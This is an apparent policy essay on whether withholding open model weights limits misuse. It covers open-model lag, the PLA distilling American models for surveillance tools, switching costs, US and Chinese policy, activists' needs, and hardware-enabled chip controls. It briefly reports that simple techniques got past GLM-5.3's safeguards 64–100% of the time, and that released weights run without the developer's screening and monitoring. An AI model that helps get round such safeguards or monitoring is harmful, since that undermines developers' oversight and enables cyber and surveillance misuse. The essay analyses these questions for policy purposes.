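A developer that can't remove an ability from a model can still decide when to publish the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai gave safety as a reason for delaying the weights of its model GLM-5.3. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given this reason for a delay before. Concordia AI had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so the researcher was not a fully independent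 source.

Z.ai said it had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights gets a model with that training but can run it without the screening and monitoring.

GLM-5.3's weights were public by mid-September. A team at Anthropic then tested the model and found that, in simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in this result, but other researchers have reported similar findings about safeguards on open models.

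The main objection to withholding weights is that the user will simply take another model. The argument has three premises:

1. Another model can do the user's task about as well.
2. The user can get that model.
3. Switching to it is cheap.

If all three are true, withholding the weights changes little. They may be true for one user and false for another, so the argument has to be tested on particular cases.

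### How far open models trail closed ones

The time by which open models lag behind closed ones shows roughly how long developers can keep the most advanced abilities out of public hands. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but on this measure the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

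Other measurements cover different abilities. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports how long a task a model can complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures hacking skills, as does Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026). *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

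| Source | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI | Hacking, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
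| Barry | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Open models do worse on the private tests, perhaps because their developers tuned them to the public ones. A small difference in scores can also represent several months of progress. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which argues against restricting open models, puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. AISI found that the same model's hacking skills matched those of closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier.

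The first premise is therefore false for about half a year for a military hacking unit that wants the strongest model available, but it has long been true for a police force that sorts posts. The developer in the Peer Review case used an 8-billion-weight Llama from 2024, so the current gap hardly matters for that task.

The gap also overstates what a single developer of open models can achieve, because its users can turn to other open models. Suppose that five developers are each due to publish an equally good model at a random time in the next 12 months. With *n* developers, the average wait for the first model is

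12 ÷ (*n* + 1) months.

If all five developers publish, the wait is 2 months. If one withholds its model, the wait rises to 2.4 months, about 12 days longer. If four do, it rises to 6 months. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer acting alone adds so little delay, and why the last one or two developers still publishing have so much influence.

### The Chinese army's access to American models

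The second premise is clearly true of the Chinese army, which already prefers Chinese models. If every American developer stopped publishing weights, a unit could still get DeepSeek for its office network.

Chinese military researchers have nevertheless used closed American models by distilling them. In July 2026 Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which the Jamestown Foundation had collected. According to AsiaOne, which carried the story, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. A team at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for software that monitors social media.

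The team used Claude to build a monitoring tool even though Anthropic does not offer it commercially in China and nobody outside the company had the model's weights.

Some of the Reuters examples are less clearly about American models. In one, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone. In another, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a compressed target-recognition model in simulated operations at sea. Engineers commonly use distillation to compress their own models, so these two papers don't by themselves show that anything came from an American company.

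Distillation is also an incomplete substitute for having the weights. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which covers a second Reuters review of more than 300 documents, explains that the technique can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an already capable Chinese open model, so they needed an open model as well as access to an American hosted one.

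The first premise depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and gave as much weight to engineering, data and model design. Moonshot AI denied an American allegation that it had distilled Kimi K3. If the official is right, American companies could slow the supply of open substitutes by monitoring their hosted models more closely. Otherwise, developers will keep releasing substitutes regardless of what those companies do.

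### What switching costs

Switching models is easiest when the model does a routine job and its output goes to a person. Some PLA notices already accept either DeepSeek or Qwen. An integrator that fine-tuned its old model has to fine-tune the new one too, but it can reuse its data, which took most of the effort.

Testing a model can cost more than training it. If an army replaces a detector it has approved for an attack drone, it has to find out how the new one fails and may need a fresh legal review. But if a developer withholds its next model, the army can keep using the version it has already tested.

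| User and task | Is there an equally good model? | Can the user get it? | Is switching cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police sorting posts in a major language | Yes, many | Yes | Yes |
| PLA office drafting and translating documents | Yes | Yes, from Chinese developers | Mostly |
| Military hackers who want the strongest model | Not openly for about six months | Perhaps, through a hosted account | Yes, once one appears |
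| Police monitoring posts in Uyghur | Few | China is building its own | Uncertain |
| Drone maker using a small object detector | Yes | Yes | Retraining is cheap, but testing may not be |

The argument that substitutes defeat a release limit is strongest for ordinary language work, which accounts for most documented cases, and weakest for hacking, where a few months' difference between models can matter a great deal.

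### The American dispute over open models

Most American proposals in 2026 were about who may use Chinese models. In the summer, officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using them. Anthropic responded that it had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", though in November the House committees still wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work.

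A ban of this kind might protect American companies from flawed or compromised software, but it would not stop the PLA or a foreign police force from using the same models. A separate ban on publishing American weights would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

More than 150 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open weights. It notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet and underlies systems that the US military uses. That is a good argument against broad limits, because they would also affect the American armed forces. The argument does not address whether a developer should publish a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task.

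The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the letter, and Nvidia profits when people run their own models because it sells the chips they use. It has also bought Hugging Face, the main repository for open models and one of the few places where anyone could delay or remove a release.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that only an open model can truly belong to its user, but that publishing it removes any possibility of gatekeeping. Schiffer likewise accepts that the concerns on both sides are real.

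### China's mix of openness and control

China's government could do far more than Washington to reduce the supply of open models, since most of the capable ones come from Chinese companies. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing hasn't decided how far to go. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in one of his four points and for ensuring "security and controllability" in the next. Officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but didn't, so they evidently considered the risks acceptable.

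Openness benefits China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, undercutting expensive American services, and helping companies that don't have enough chips to serve every customer themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead China to end this openness, because the state already checks identities and monitors the platforms that dissidents would need to reach people. Webster finds a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible reason for ending it.

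The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. A related CNAS article, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes draft Chinese export controls as a potential shift away from the country's long embrace of open models.

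Such controls would affect foreign armies and police forces that rely on new Chinese releases, but they would not keep the models from China's own army, because the developers could supply it privately. By Raschka's measure, switching from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo would set the foreign users back about 84 days, and they could keep every Chinese model they had already downloaded. But they would then depend on a few American developers, and any one of those developers could affect them much more by withholding a model.

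### Activists who need open models

Restrictions also affect the people states are trying to watch. Gladstein (2026), who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that a dissident planning a protest can't safely ask a hosted model for help. The company can read the request, a government can demand it, and a spy or dishonest employee can steal it. Hosted models also generally require a payment card, which many people living under authoritarian governments don't have.

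The foundation has trained activists to use AI, and Gladstein has seen them build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests more securely. This is an advocate's account of the foundation's own work. Gladstein admits that local AI is at an early stage and models small enough for a phone can't yet run the personal assistants activists need. A local model also doesn't help much if the police seize the laptop.

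Still, a serious problem with broad limits is that they could leave a dissident worse off relative to a secret police force, even if both can partly get around them. Open weights give both of them privacy, but a state that loses access can pay for its own model, hire an integrator or get help from a friendly government. A dissident may have only a hosted service that keeps records.

### Checks built into chips

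Gomes wants to leave the weights open and put the checks in the hardware. One proposal, FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), would put a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor on each AI chip. The processor could certify a fact about the chip's work, for example that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the model or the data. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

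1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on approved chips, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies.
3. Chips report regularly that they are following the rules, and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

The second rule would be a large change, because people couldn't freely copy a model that ran only on approved chips. Such a model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

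Gomes suggests that chips in military computers with no outside connection could each carry a licence that the chip checks by itself. The chip would slow down or stop unless someone renewed the licence from time to time. This is technically plausible, but an army would be reluctant to buy chips that a foreign authority could switch off, and the PLA already values models that run on Chinese chips.

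Records kept under the rules would also show the size of a job but not its purpose. Training ChatBIT would have been far too small a job to count, and a chip can't distinguish a translation for a tourist from one for an intelligence officer. Older chips without the new processor would keep working for years.

Gomes acknowledges most of these limits, along with a worse danger, that governments could use the controls to shut down computing they find inconvenient. Controls that could stop a secret police force could also stop the dissidents it watches, so safeguards would matter a great deal. The proposed ones include requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, keeping public logs, and having rules expire unless someone renews them.

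Gomes argues against restricting access on the grounds that users will move to channels nobody can observe. The evidence includes a smuggling network that handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. People do evade restrictions on chips and AI tools, but these examples don't show what happens when a developer withholds weights, which users can't smuggle unless somebody leaks them.

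### When delay is worth having

Withholding a model can be useful even if it only delays access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They had about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone.

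Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Still, the head start gave defenders useful time to look for flaws when attackers could otherwise have been looking for the same ones.

People under surveillance have no equivalent of a security update. Five more months might give a parliament time to pass a law or a court time to hear a case, in countries where either would restrain the police. Elsewhere, the delay would only postpone the harm. That can still help someone who uses the time to leave the country, but it is a weak reason to keep a useful model from everyone else.

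Delay also helps because a developer can't take weights back after publishing them. If the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, most legitimate users can have it straight away, and the developer can see what people try to do with it. From a few months of records, it might learn that contractors are building monitoring tools, as OpenAI did. It could then hold the weights back for longer or remove a narrow ability before publishing them. Delay mainly hurts people who need to run the model privately, including hospitals and the activists Gladstein describes.

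Military buyers would probably work around a short delay. Many PLA tenders set deadlines of three to six months, so a supplier that had to wait four months for a better model would probably deliver the system with the current one. The PLA would get a somewhat worse product and could replace the model later. For sorting posts or drafting reports, the difference might be too small to notice.
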